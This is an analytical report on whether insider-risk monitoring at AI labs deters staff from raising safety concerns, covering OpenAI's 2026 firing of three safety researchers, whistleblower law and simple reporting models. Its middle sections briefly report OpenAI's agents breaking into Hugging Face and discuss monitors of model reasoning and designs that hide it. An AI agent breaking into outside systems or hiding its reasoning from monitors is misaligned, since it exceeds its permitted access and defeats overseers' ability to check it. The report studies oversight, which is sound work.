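A case at the Food and Drug Administration shows what can happen without such a barrier. In 2010 the agency began monitoring the computers of scientists who had complained to Congress about its reviews of medical devices. It suspected them of leaking companies' confidential information, but its software also captured their messages to congressional staff and lawyers. The health department's inspector general later criticized the agency for not properly considering the legal issues before it started.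 The monitoring began before the 2011 order and did not involve a classified network, so the case shows a general danger of workplace monitoring rather than a failure of the order's safeguards.

Federal surveys cannot show whether the safeguards work either. Perceived reprisal for whistleblowing rose while agencies built their insider-threat programs, but the surveys included many people who never use a classified network, and much else changed between 2010 and 2016. A better test would ask the employees covered by monitoring, before and after their agency introduced it, whether they would contact an inspector general from work.

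### Coworkers as a source of warnings

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argue that, to prevent insider incidents, employers should rely less on restrictions and punishment and more on *positive deterrence*, which means treating employees in ways that make them want to act in the organization's interest. In a 2016 study, they linked fewer insider incidents to higher *perceived organizational support*, employees' belief that their employer values their work and cares about their well-being.

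The evidence is preliminary and comes largely from a small survey in which security specialists, rather than employees, described their organizations. A specialist who had just dealt with a theft might have rated the workplace more harshly. An organization might also tighten its rules after an incident, making staff feel less supported. Still, the idea fits the finding that trust in an employer is closely tied to how people react to monitoring.

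Employees who feel supported may also be more willing to report a security problem. Coworkers can notice things that logs don't record, such as a colleague who boasts about a job with a competitor or asks for a password he doesn't need. But in research for the US Defense Department in the early 2000s, people with security clearances were much more willing to report an obvious threat, such as suspected espionage, than a colleague's drinking or money problems. Such problems rarely lead to espionage, and a report could end the colleague's career.

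An insider-risk program that frightens coworkers can therefore receive fewer warnings from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the valve company detects 40% of thefts through its logs. Coworkers notice half of all thefts and report 60% of those, or 30% of all thefts. If the two sources are independent, the company detects 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58% of thefts. Stricter monitoring then raises the share detected through logs to 50%, but coworkers become wary of the security team and report only 30% of the thefts they notice, or 15% of all thefts. The company now detects 1 − 0.5 × 0.85 = 57.5% of thefts, slightly fewer than before it paid for better logs.

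The same loss of trust could affect safety. An engineer who sees security staff treat a helpful colleague as a suspect may decide not to report anything to them, whether a theft or a missing pressure test. A company that urges employees to report each other's odd behavior may catch more thieves but make employees less willing to discuss problems openly. It would probably do better to ask for reports of specific acts, such as sharing a password, than of anyone who seems disgruntled, since that may well describe a person with an unresolved safety concern.

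### Can any one safeguard take the credit?

None of these cases shows which safeguard makes reporting possible. Aviation has an independent recipient for reports, legal limits on their use, strong unions and a regulator that wants the information, and most of these were in place when ASRS began. At Millstone, the managers, complaint channels and outside oversight all changed within about two years. An employer that copied only the gatekeeper or only the hotline could not expect the same results.

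Pilots also differ from other employees in ways that may make reporting easier. They share the danger with their passengers, so they have a personal reason to want hazards fixed. Human error appears in more than 70% of the reports ASRS had received by the mid-1990s, and many reporters described their own mistakes. Someone who admits to misreading an altitude risks less conflict with her employer than someone who accuses a senior manager of hiding a failed test.

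The monitoring also differs. Flight data shows how a crew flew but not whether a pilot later wrote to NASA, while the engineer's employer might learn of the report from its logs. Aviation is therefore good evidence that people will speak up when their employer measures their work closely, but much weaker evidence that they will when the employer can also watch them report.

Airlines could test part of this. They usually start flight-data monitoring on 15 to 25 planes of a single type and add others later. During that period, an airline could compare crews' safety reports on monitored and unmonitored aircraft to see whether monitoring changed how often they reported. It would need to adjust for differences in routes and experience, and the result would apply only to monitoring with aviation's protections.

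## What is known about monitoring and speaking up inside AI labs?

AI labs are hiring more people to catch spies and leakers, and they have good reason to. Three researchers whom OpenAI fired after a leak inquiry in autumn 2026 say their former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns, while OpenAI says it does not fire anyone for raising them. No lab publishes figures showing whether its employees raise concerns more or less often than before. The evidence comes from job advertisements, court filings, company statements, former employees, and news reports that rely heavily on unnamed employees. Most of it concerns OpenAI, with much less about Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

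### The threat from insiders

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV.

On October 13, 2026, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of a Saudi national who had been working at OpenAI as an engineer. It accuses him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool for OpenAI staff to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which of them would probably meet Saudi ministers. He often communicated with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to hire him for a new AI business in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI fired him. He pleaded not guilty on November 6, and the case has not yet reached a verdict.

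In *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), researchers say AI companies need tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. The case also suggests that an internal AI tool can reveal a lot about its users. The same logs that identify an employee researching executives' travel could identify one researching a safety failure.

### Whom the labs are hiring

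The best-known hiring figures come from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks the job market. Reuters used its data in a November 12, 2026 report, and *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives the yearly counts.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | – | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | – | – | 16 |

The counts for Anthropic and OpenAI more than doubled in a year, but it is unclear whether they measure hires or job postings. Ma writes that Anthropic hired 33 employees for counterintelligence work, while the Straits Times' *Help wanted*, a copy of the Reuters report, refers to roles that companies "posted", which may not have been filled. The totals are also small, and both companies have been growing. Some of these jobs involve tracking foreign hackers, so the figures do not show how many people investigate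 the labs' own staff.

Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes several job advertisements for insider-risk staff. OpenAI is seeking a senior global security investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, for a salary of $230,400 to $500,000 plus shares. The investigator would look for threats before they cause harm, using logs, access records, public information and interviews, and would work with the human resources, legal and IT departments. In early 2024 OpenAI had advertised for a more junior insider-risk investigator, with three years' experience and a salary of $140,000 to $275,000.

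Anthropic's insider-risk investigator would follow up technical alerts, run investigations and hold sensitive interviews with employees when necessary. Both companies want people who can use software that pools security logs, detects sensitive data leaving the company and flags unusual behavior by individual users. Anthropic also expects its investigator to use Claude, its AI model, to speed up the work. Reading an employee's logs once took so long that they might have gone unread for years, but AI tools make that less likely.

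Former intelligence officials also advise the labs at a senior level. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on Anthropic's national security advisory council. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also hired from the CIA.

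These advertisements describe what investigators should be able to do, but not how often investigators look at an employee's records or what would make them stop if they found that she was preparing a report to a regulator.

### The leak inquiry at OpenAI

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the Hindustan Times' copy of a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives the fullest account of how OpenAI came to fire Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety.

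The background was a disagreement about how future models should reason. Current reasoning models write out many of their intermediate steps, and researchers read these to see what a model is doing and why. In the summer of 2026, some staff at AI companies discussed designs for models that would reason for longer but write less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorized him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

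Korbak had a separate reason to talk to Greenblatt. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems, conduct a limited investigation, and Korbak became its main technical contact. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically.

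On September 1 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI began a leak inquiry. Its security team called in several employees, including Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set those messages to disappear.

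A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates this to October 1. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and the verbal explanations they describe differ.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer |
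|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with a third party through channels OpenAI had not approved | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

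All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies giving any to The Information. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself.

On October 8 the researchers published a letter telling OpenAI's safety leadership that the way the company had handled and announced the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note that The Indian Express (2026) printed in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a significant breach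 of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They added, "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns." OpenAI later referred to a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but it has not published details.

On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by November 13.

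### Was it retaliation?

Outsiders cannot tell from the published facts whether OpenAI retaliated. It may have caught people who mishandled secrets, or used a leak inquiry to remove critics. Balesni himself has said that part of him hopes it was only a "badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

All three were outspoken about safety, but this proves little about whether the leak inquiry was honest. Employees who work closely with outside safety groups are likely to have safety concerns, and they are also obvious suspects when a secret seems to have reached one of those groups. A leak inquiry could therefore fall mainly on people who speak up, whether or not it was honest.

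The disappearing messages are just as ambiguous, since an investigator may see them as concealment, while Korbak calls them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. The deleted messages might also have been the best evidence of whether the researchers had shared anything confidential. An employee who deletes her messages cannot use them to clear herself, but keeping them exposes all of them if her employer asks to see her phone. Employees may have assumed that they could contact an auditor or a regulator privately on a personal phone, and this inquiry gives them reason to doubt it.

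OpenAI dismissed three people without saying publicly what any of them did. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, this could frighten colleagues who have broken no rule, because they cannot tell what is allowed. Their safest response would be to avoid outside safety groups altogether. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company had also fired two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024.

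There is little direct evidence that employees have become afraid. Korbak says colleagues are telling him they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The three have an interest in saying so, and the colleagues are unnamed, though people who fear being fired are unlikely to volunteer their names. OpenAI, which has an equal interest in denying it, says that it has critical debates about safety every day and that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organizations.

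Clearer rules might reduce the fear. In October, Anthropic announced that METR staff would get "employee-like access" to its systems, and said that its employees should share information with METR except in certain categories. These include model architectures, because Anthropic considers the risk of leaks too high. Anthropic employees therefore know more about what they may say to METR, but an employee worried about a design that hides a model's reasoning, as the three at OpenAI were, could not show METR the design.

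### Staff warnings that reportedly changed little

Employees at OpenAI had been asking for better security for years. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff took concerns to top leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They warned that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. One reason was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects they didn't work on. Some employees came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

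In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after a hacker stole details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

OpenAI eventually acted on some of these problems. It says it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. An employee who had complained in 2022 would have waited years to see that change. If the warnings contributed to the changes, employees may not have known.

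In a second set of warnings, two employees told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites *The New York Times*. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. On October 29, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident with new monitors, they flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. This suggests that the two employees had identified a real weakness, although it is easier to design a monitor for an attack that has already happened.

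In both accounts, people spoke up and believed that little came of it, which is consistent with futility. But warnings that executives act on promptly rarely make the news, so these cases cannot show how often OpenAI listens.

The security warnings also show that employers do not always impose monitoring against employees' wishes, since some of OpenAI's staff wanted tighter controls. But when those controls limit who can see a project, fewer people can notice that it is dangerous, and anyone who reports it is easier to identify.

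### Contracts and shares

In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. According to Bullock and Arnold (2025), the terms would have indefinitely barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce them.

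*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million in shares at risk. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", objecting to broad confidentiality agreements. The *Washington Post* has also reported on a non-disparagement clause at DeepMind.

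On its face, such a clause restricts only public criticism, but employees may think it also covers telling a manager about a problem. In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements seemed to require them to seek permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI said it had never meant to stop them from going to one, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

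Shares can also discourage internal reports, even without any clause about criticism. OpenAI employs most of its staff at will, and people it dismisses may lose large future payouts. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which could make those payouts larger and easier to turn into cash. Having more to lose raises L, the loss from punishment in the decision rule. With little monitoring, the engineer in the original example faced an expected downside of 2.2 and reported. If L were twice as large and monitoring stayed the same, the expected downside would be 0.2 × 0.3 × 40 + 1 = 3.4, which exceeds her benefit of 3, so she would stay silent.

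Wealth could also have the opposite effect. An employee who has already sold valuable shares can afford to lose her job, and AI researchers with rare skills may quickly find another. Near and Miceli expected such people to report more readily.

### Published reporting policies

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its agreements. Transformer, a publication about AI, says the policy is quite general and lacks detail about specific protections. Reports go through the company's legal team, which would also have to defend the company. If the new security investigator works with that team, as the advertisement implies, the lawyers who receive employees' reports may also be helping to search for leakers. OpenAI could reduce this conflict by sending reports to someone who has no role in leak inquiries.

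In December 2025, Anthropic was about to publish its own whistleblowing policy, though no scandal had prompted it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for labs to publish these policies, rates OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, DeepMind and Mistral. It lists only OpenAI's policy as public, though the ratings may predate Anthropic's publication. AIWI credits none of the six with publishing results, such as how many reports they receive, how many they resolve, or what share of reporters later leave the company. It rates only openness, so a lab with a weak policy could still score well.

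AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He would not name the company.

### What the law protects

Most of the leading American labs have many staff in California. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, the most important existing protection for these employees is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It forbids employers to retaliate against workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, whether to the government or inside the company. It does not protect workers who report a serious danger that breaks no law. This is a large gap for AI because lawmakers have not yet regulated many of the risks that worry safety researchers.

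California narrowed the gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law bars companies that train the most advanced models from punishing a covered employee for disclosing a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also protects covered employees who report violations of the act.

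SB 53 requires the largest developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation, and must share reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The monthly updates could reduce employees' sense that speaking up is futile.

However, the act covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who found the same danger would have to rely on section 1102.5. Transformer notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for what they could disclose.

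The law also limits who may receive a protected report. Recipients include the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate or fix the problem, but not outside safety organizations or journalists. Korbak, Balesni and Wang worked on safety, so the law may have protected them when they raised some of their concerns inside OpenAI, but probably not when they discussed the same concerns with Greenblatt.

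Even a protected employee may struggle to prove why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Koch is one of the coauthors, who chose the example to support their argument for stronger federal law. It still illustrates the problem fairly, because outsiders can't verify either account.

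Members of both parties in Congress have backed a federal AI whistleblower bill, but in August 2026 Sayidali and colleagues urged lawmakers to expand the proposals before passing them. AIWI says the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive covers violations of the AI Act.

### What employees have told researchers

AIWI has interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies, and says that a large share of them did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. Its research also suggests that employees suspect a report would be ineffective, or even a trap that could make their working lives harder. One person found it "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures directly. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

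According to at least one former employee, managers would automatically learn if someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. If this is true, the company was monitoring people who were only learning how to report. It may not have meant any harm, since employers commonly track who completes training. But an employee who knew about the tracking might reasonably avoid the course, and so know less about the safest way to raise a concern.

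AIWI's interviews are the closest thing to direct evidence on why lab employees stay silent, and they include signs of both fear and a belief that speaking up is futile. The evidence is weak, however, because AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how it found them, and employees who distrust their employer have more reason to talk to an organization that supports whistleblowers.

A larger survey may be more informative. AIWI developed it with Coventry University and opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns people could raise, what prevents them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

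The survey's design shows how hard it is to study people who may be under surveillance. AIWI tells participants to use a personal device and a private network, does not record internet addresses, and lets people skip any question, including which company they work for. Because these protections make it harder to confirm that participants work at a lab, AIWI controls invitations and asks about small details that only insiders would know. The results may still understate fear if the employees who most fear monitoring don't take part, or overstate it if those with grievances are keener to answer. AIWI does not plan to compare companies, so the results may not show whether employees of closely monitored labs are more afraid than others.

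### Employees who do speak up

Many AI company employees are willing to express concern in public. More than 1,100 signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research can keep up. Wang signed it while she worked at OpenAI. Some current employees have also criticized their employers by name. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy.

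In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". AI workers also speak up inside the companies. Six people told reporters that some were urging top executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Before the leak inquiry, Balesni posted Greenblatt's proposal in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist.

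The fired researchers' letter supports this picture of OpenAI before October. They wrote that they had been able to raise safety concerns, disagree openly and consult independent experts, and that the company had encouraged this. OpenAI already had insider-risk investigators in 2024, so by the researchers' account there was a good deal of open disagreement alongside some monitoring. If the atmosphere did change in October, it was more likely because of how the company acted on the results of an investigation than because it had a security team.

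This is good evidence that lab employees are not generally too frightened to speak, but weaker evidence that they would report a specific danger at their own company. Signing a letter about the pace of the whole industry doesn't require accusing a manager or revealing a secret, and each signatory shares the risk with a thousand others, unlike an employee who reports that her own team hid a failed safety test. The letter's position was also not very rebellious, since Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both endorsed slowing down in September.

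Employees signed the letter during the summer, before OpenAI fired the three researchers, so the letter is not evidence of how people behaved afterward. After Coxon resigned, many employees talked at private dinners or in encrypted chats, where employers could not easily see them, although others used office messaging channels. The dozen employees who described these conversations to reporters did so anonymously.

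### What is missing

The most important gap is the lack of data on internal reporting before and after a lab increased its monitoring. Without that data, nobody can say whether the growth of security teams or the dismissals at OpenAI have changed how often employees raise concerns. Dismissed researchers can describe the fear they hear about, and a company can point to lively debates, but these accounts don't measure the change.

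SB 53 requires large AI developers to share employees' anonymous reports, and the company's responses, with their directors every quarter, so directors probably know how many covered employees have used the anonymous channel since January. They would not see concerns that employees raised only with a manager or kept to themselves.

Outsiders also don't know what each lab records about its staff, who can search those records, or whether investigators have ever come across a protected report and what they did next. The labs don't publish how many employees say they suffered retaliation, and there is no equivalent of the federal surveys that the Merit Systems Protection Board has repeated since 1980.

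Even complete counts of employee reports for 2026 would be hard to interpret, because several things changed that year. The duty to offer an anonymous channel began in January, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI fired the three researchers in October. OpenAI and Anthropic also both added security staff during the year. A rise in reports after July could mean that employees felt safer or that they had more to worry about.

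## What does the evidence predict for AI labs with intensive insider-risk programs?

An AI lab that greatly expands its insider-risk program will probably hear fewer early, uncertain warnings from its staff. A dismissal that colleagues think is unfair will probably do more to deter staff from speaking up than the logging of their activity. Both predictions rest on research in other workplaces, because nobody has published figures on how often a lab's employees raised concerns before and after it increased monitoring. All the predictions in this section are therefore held with at most moderate confidence, which means roughly a two-in-three chance of being right. Low confidence means slightly better than even.

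### What an intensive program includes

The techniques behind advanced AI models are hard to protect because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, describes five cumulative levels of protection. Some measures at the middle levels could affect whether employees speak up.

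| Level | Meant to stop | Measures include |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Most opportunistic professional hackers | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; protecting whistleblowers |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that flags unusual behavior; spot checks; formal compartments with their own nondisclosure agreements |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Insider-risk surveillance; a duty to report relationships; review of publications; "canary traps" |

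A lab that followed this order would protect whistleblowers before monitoring behavior. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list slower development and less collaboration among the drawbacks of the higher levels. Those levels may also lead staff to raise fewer warnings.

In a canary trap, security staff put a slightly different false detail in each employee's copy of a document, so that if a copy leaks, they can identify who leaked it. The trap would also identify an employee who gave her copy to a regulator, and she would have unknowingly given the regulator false information.

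Employees who criticize their lab can also look like insider threats. Under the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a lab would combine technical and nontechnical information about employees and use warning signs to target its monitoring. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists personal grievances and "misguided ideological motivations" among the motives for insider attacks. An engineer who has complained for months that her lab is reckless might seem to have both, so a security team could end up watching the lab's critics without meaning to punish dissent.

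### Logging compared with a visible dismissal

Logging cannot deter an employee who doesn't know about it, so a lab that adds logging without announcing it will probably see little immediate change in reporting (moderate confidence).

Security teams often want employees to know they are being monitored. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies lessons from personnel security to AI, describes "deterrence communications" that make would-be insider threats feel vulnerable to detection. Potential whistleblowers see these messages too.

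A dismissal can raise both p(identified) and p(punished) for everyone who hears about it. With little monitoring, the engineer in the earlier examples expects a benefit of 3 from reporting and a cost of 2.2, so she reports. Suppose a colleague's dismissal makes her raise her estimate of p(identified) from 0.2 to 0.4 and her estimate of p(punished) from 0.3 to 0.4. Her expected cost becomes 0.4 × 0.4 × 20 + 1 = 4.2, so she stays silent even though the company has installed no new monitoring software. A sharp fall in reporting is therefore more likely after a contested dismissal than after new logging (moderate confidence).

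A company's denial of retaliation may not reassure anyone. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* pointed out that a company that had retaliated would have strong incentives not to admit it. If honest and retaliating companies would issue the same denial, it should not change an employee's view of which kind she works for. The same weakness applies to OpenAI's promise to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, made in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

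In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the firings would chill speech whatever the truth was, and that only "costly or otherwise credible signals" could show that OpenAI accepts open dialogue. OpenAI could send such a signal by letting an independent lawyer read the investigation file and publish a conclusion, since a company that had retaliated would be unlikely to risk that.

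It is unclear how long the fear would last. Before his dismissal, Tomek Korbak posted that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did. Employees had therefore seen the company tolerate blunt criticism, and may trust it again if other critics keep their jobs.

### Which concerns would employees withhold first?

Employees would probably withhold ambiguous concerns first (moderate confidence). Suppose monitoring raised an engineer's chance of being identified from 0.2 to 0.4, and so raised her expected loss from speaking up from 2.2 to 3.4. She would no longer report a concern with a 0.3 chance of success, which has an expected benefit of 3, but she would still report one with a 0.6 chance, which has an expected benefit of 6.

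When North Carolina cut unemployment benefits, workers filed fewer harassment charges, and the charges they stopped filing were mostly weak ones, which fits this prediction. But in the Hamburg laboratory experiment, the threat of dismissal suppressed true and false reports about equally, so doubtful reports may not always disappear first.

The law also better protects reports of clear-cut wrongdoing. LawAI notes that California's general whistleblower law forbids company policies that stop employees from reporting lawbreaking, but does not cover dangers that break no law.

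Employees who feel watched may also avoid the searches they need to confirm an early suspicion. A lab at RAND's third level would monitor unusual user behavior and the flow of information between compartments.

Waiting for proof may be especially harmful in AI. Of the cases that Beri and Baker studied, 19 involved ongoing wrongdoing with a known end. The wrongdoing in those cases lasted a median of about three years, so a whistleblower who hesitated for a year could often still stop some of the harm. But an AI lab can train and release a new model in under a year.

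Insider-risk programs may also keep employees from raising concerns they would normally discuss with outsiders (moderate confidence). The OpenAI dispute involved contact with outside safety groups about designs that make a model's reasoning harder to read. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI acknowledged in the documentation for its Astra model a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor that reasoning. This concern is difficult to report because such a design may break no law, any harm lies in the future, and an outsider can hardly assess it without learning something about a closely guarded technique.

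Auditors who work inside a lab could give employees an approved outsider to talk to. OpenAI ran a pilot with researchers from METR and Redwood Research, but METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to the Hindustan Times.

### Which employees would fall silent?

Employees whose right to stay in the country depends on their job would probably stop speaking up sooner than colleagues who are citizens (moderate confidence). The closest evidence is the study of Secure Communities, in which immigration enforcement made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about working conditions. Those workers differ greatly from AI researchers, but a researcher on a work visa who was dismissed could also have to leave the country.

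Beri and Baker suggest granting S visas to foreign AI whistleblowers. The United States reserves these visas for people who help with criminal or terrorism cases, so someone who reports a danger that involves no crime may not qualify.

Junior staff would probably stop speaking up before senior staff did (moderate confidence). People lower in a hierarchy tend to feel less safe, and new employees may not know whom to tell. About 80% of the insiders in Beri and Baker's sample were mid-level employees or executives, which fits the prediction. But senior people also learn about more wrongdoing, and their cases may be more likely to become famous, which could also explain the figure.

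Employees with large unvested shareholdings would probably speak up less (low confidence), although wealth from shares already sold could make others more willing to. AIWI cites an online post claiming that OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. This suggests that financial incentives can keep people quiet, though many of those former employees may have had no criticism to make.

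Contractors and interns may be easier to dismiss than permanent staff. In *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, the Whistleblowing International Network recommends that the law protect them too.

### Would concerns move outside or disappear?

Most of the concerns that employees stopped raising internally would probably never reach anyone who could act on them, but a few serious ones would surface outside the lab (moderate confidence). Fear of dismissal also suppresses complaints to regulators, and contacting outsiders is riskier for employees when the lab monitors their devices and requires them to report relationships.

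A lab could not easily replace employees' reports with audits. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) reports that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. AIWI campaigns for stronger whistleblower protection, but its point may apply even more to AI, since auditors know less about what to look for when a danger is new.

Employees can also leave. In 2024, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI, including two whom the company had reportedly fired. One of them, Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the safety of future AI systems, resigned and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A resignation like his can warn outsiders, but it leaves one fewer person inside to notice problems.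 If the people most willing to object leave first, those who remain will be less likely to report the next problem.

More concerns could go unreported if a government became a partner in secret AI work. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicts that a lab training AGI in secret would bring in the White House early, so the president would see any whistleblower as a traitor. Employees who expected that would have little reason to report to the government. This forecast is about a possible project, not current labs.

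### What if several people see the same hazard?

A lab can still learn about a hazard if one employee stays silent but another reports it. If each of *n* observers independently reports with probability *p*, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Situation | p | n | At least one report, independent decisions | At least one report, shared fear |
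|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 0.5 | 5 | 97% | – |
| Employees become more afraid | 0.35 | 5 | 88% | 61% |
| Compartments limit who sees the hazard | 0.5 | 2 | 75% | – |
| Both changes | 0.35 | 2 | 58% | 49% |

In this example, if employees decide independently, the two changes together raise the chance that nobody reports from 3% to 42%, and compartments contribute more to the increase than fear does.

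However, colleagues hear about the same dismissals, so they tend to be afraid at the same time. For the last column, suppose that employees are all calm half the time and all frightened the other half, and that each would report with probability 0.65 when calm and 0.05 when frightened. The average is still 0.35. With five observers, the lab is almost certain to get a report in a calm period but has only a 23% chance of one in a frightened period, which averages to 61%.

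Shared fear lowers the chance that anyone reports a hazard, because people are willing to report mostly during the same calm periods. Several people may then report the same hazard when one report would have been enough, and the extra reports cannot make up for the silence at other times. In the extreme case, where all five observers always make the same decision, the chance of a report is 35%, the same as with a single observer.

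Colleagues can also make each other more likely to speak up, by pooling evidence or speaking first. The formula also assumes that one report is enough, which is too optimistic if managers dismiss it.

Compartments can also reduce *p*, because an employer that knows only two people saw a hazard has a 50% chance of guessing who reported it.

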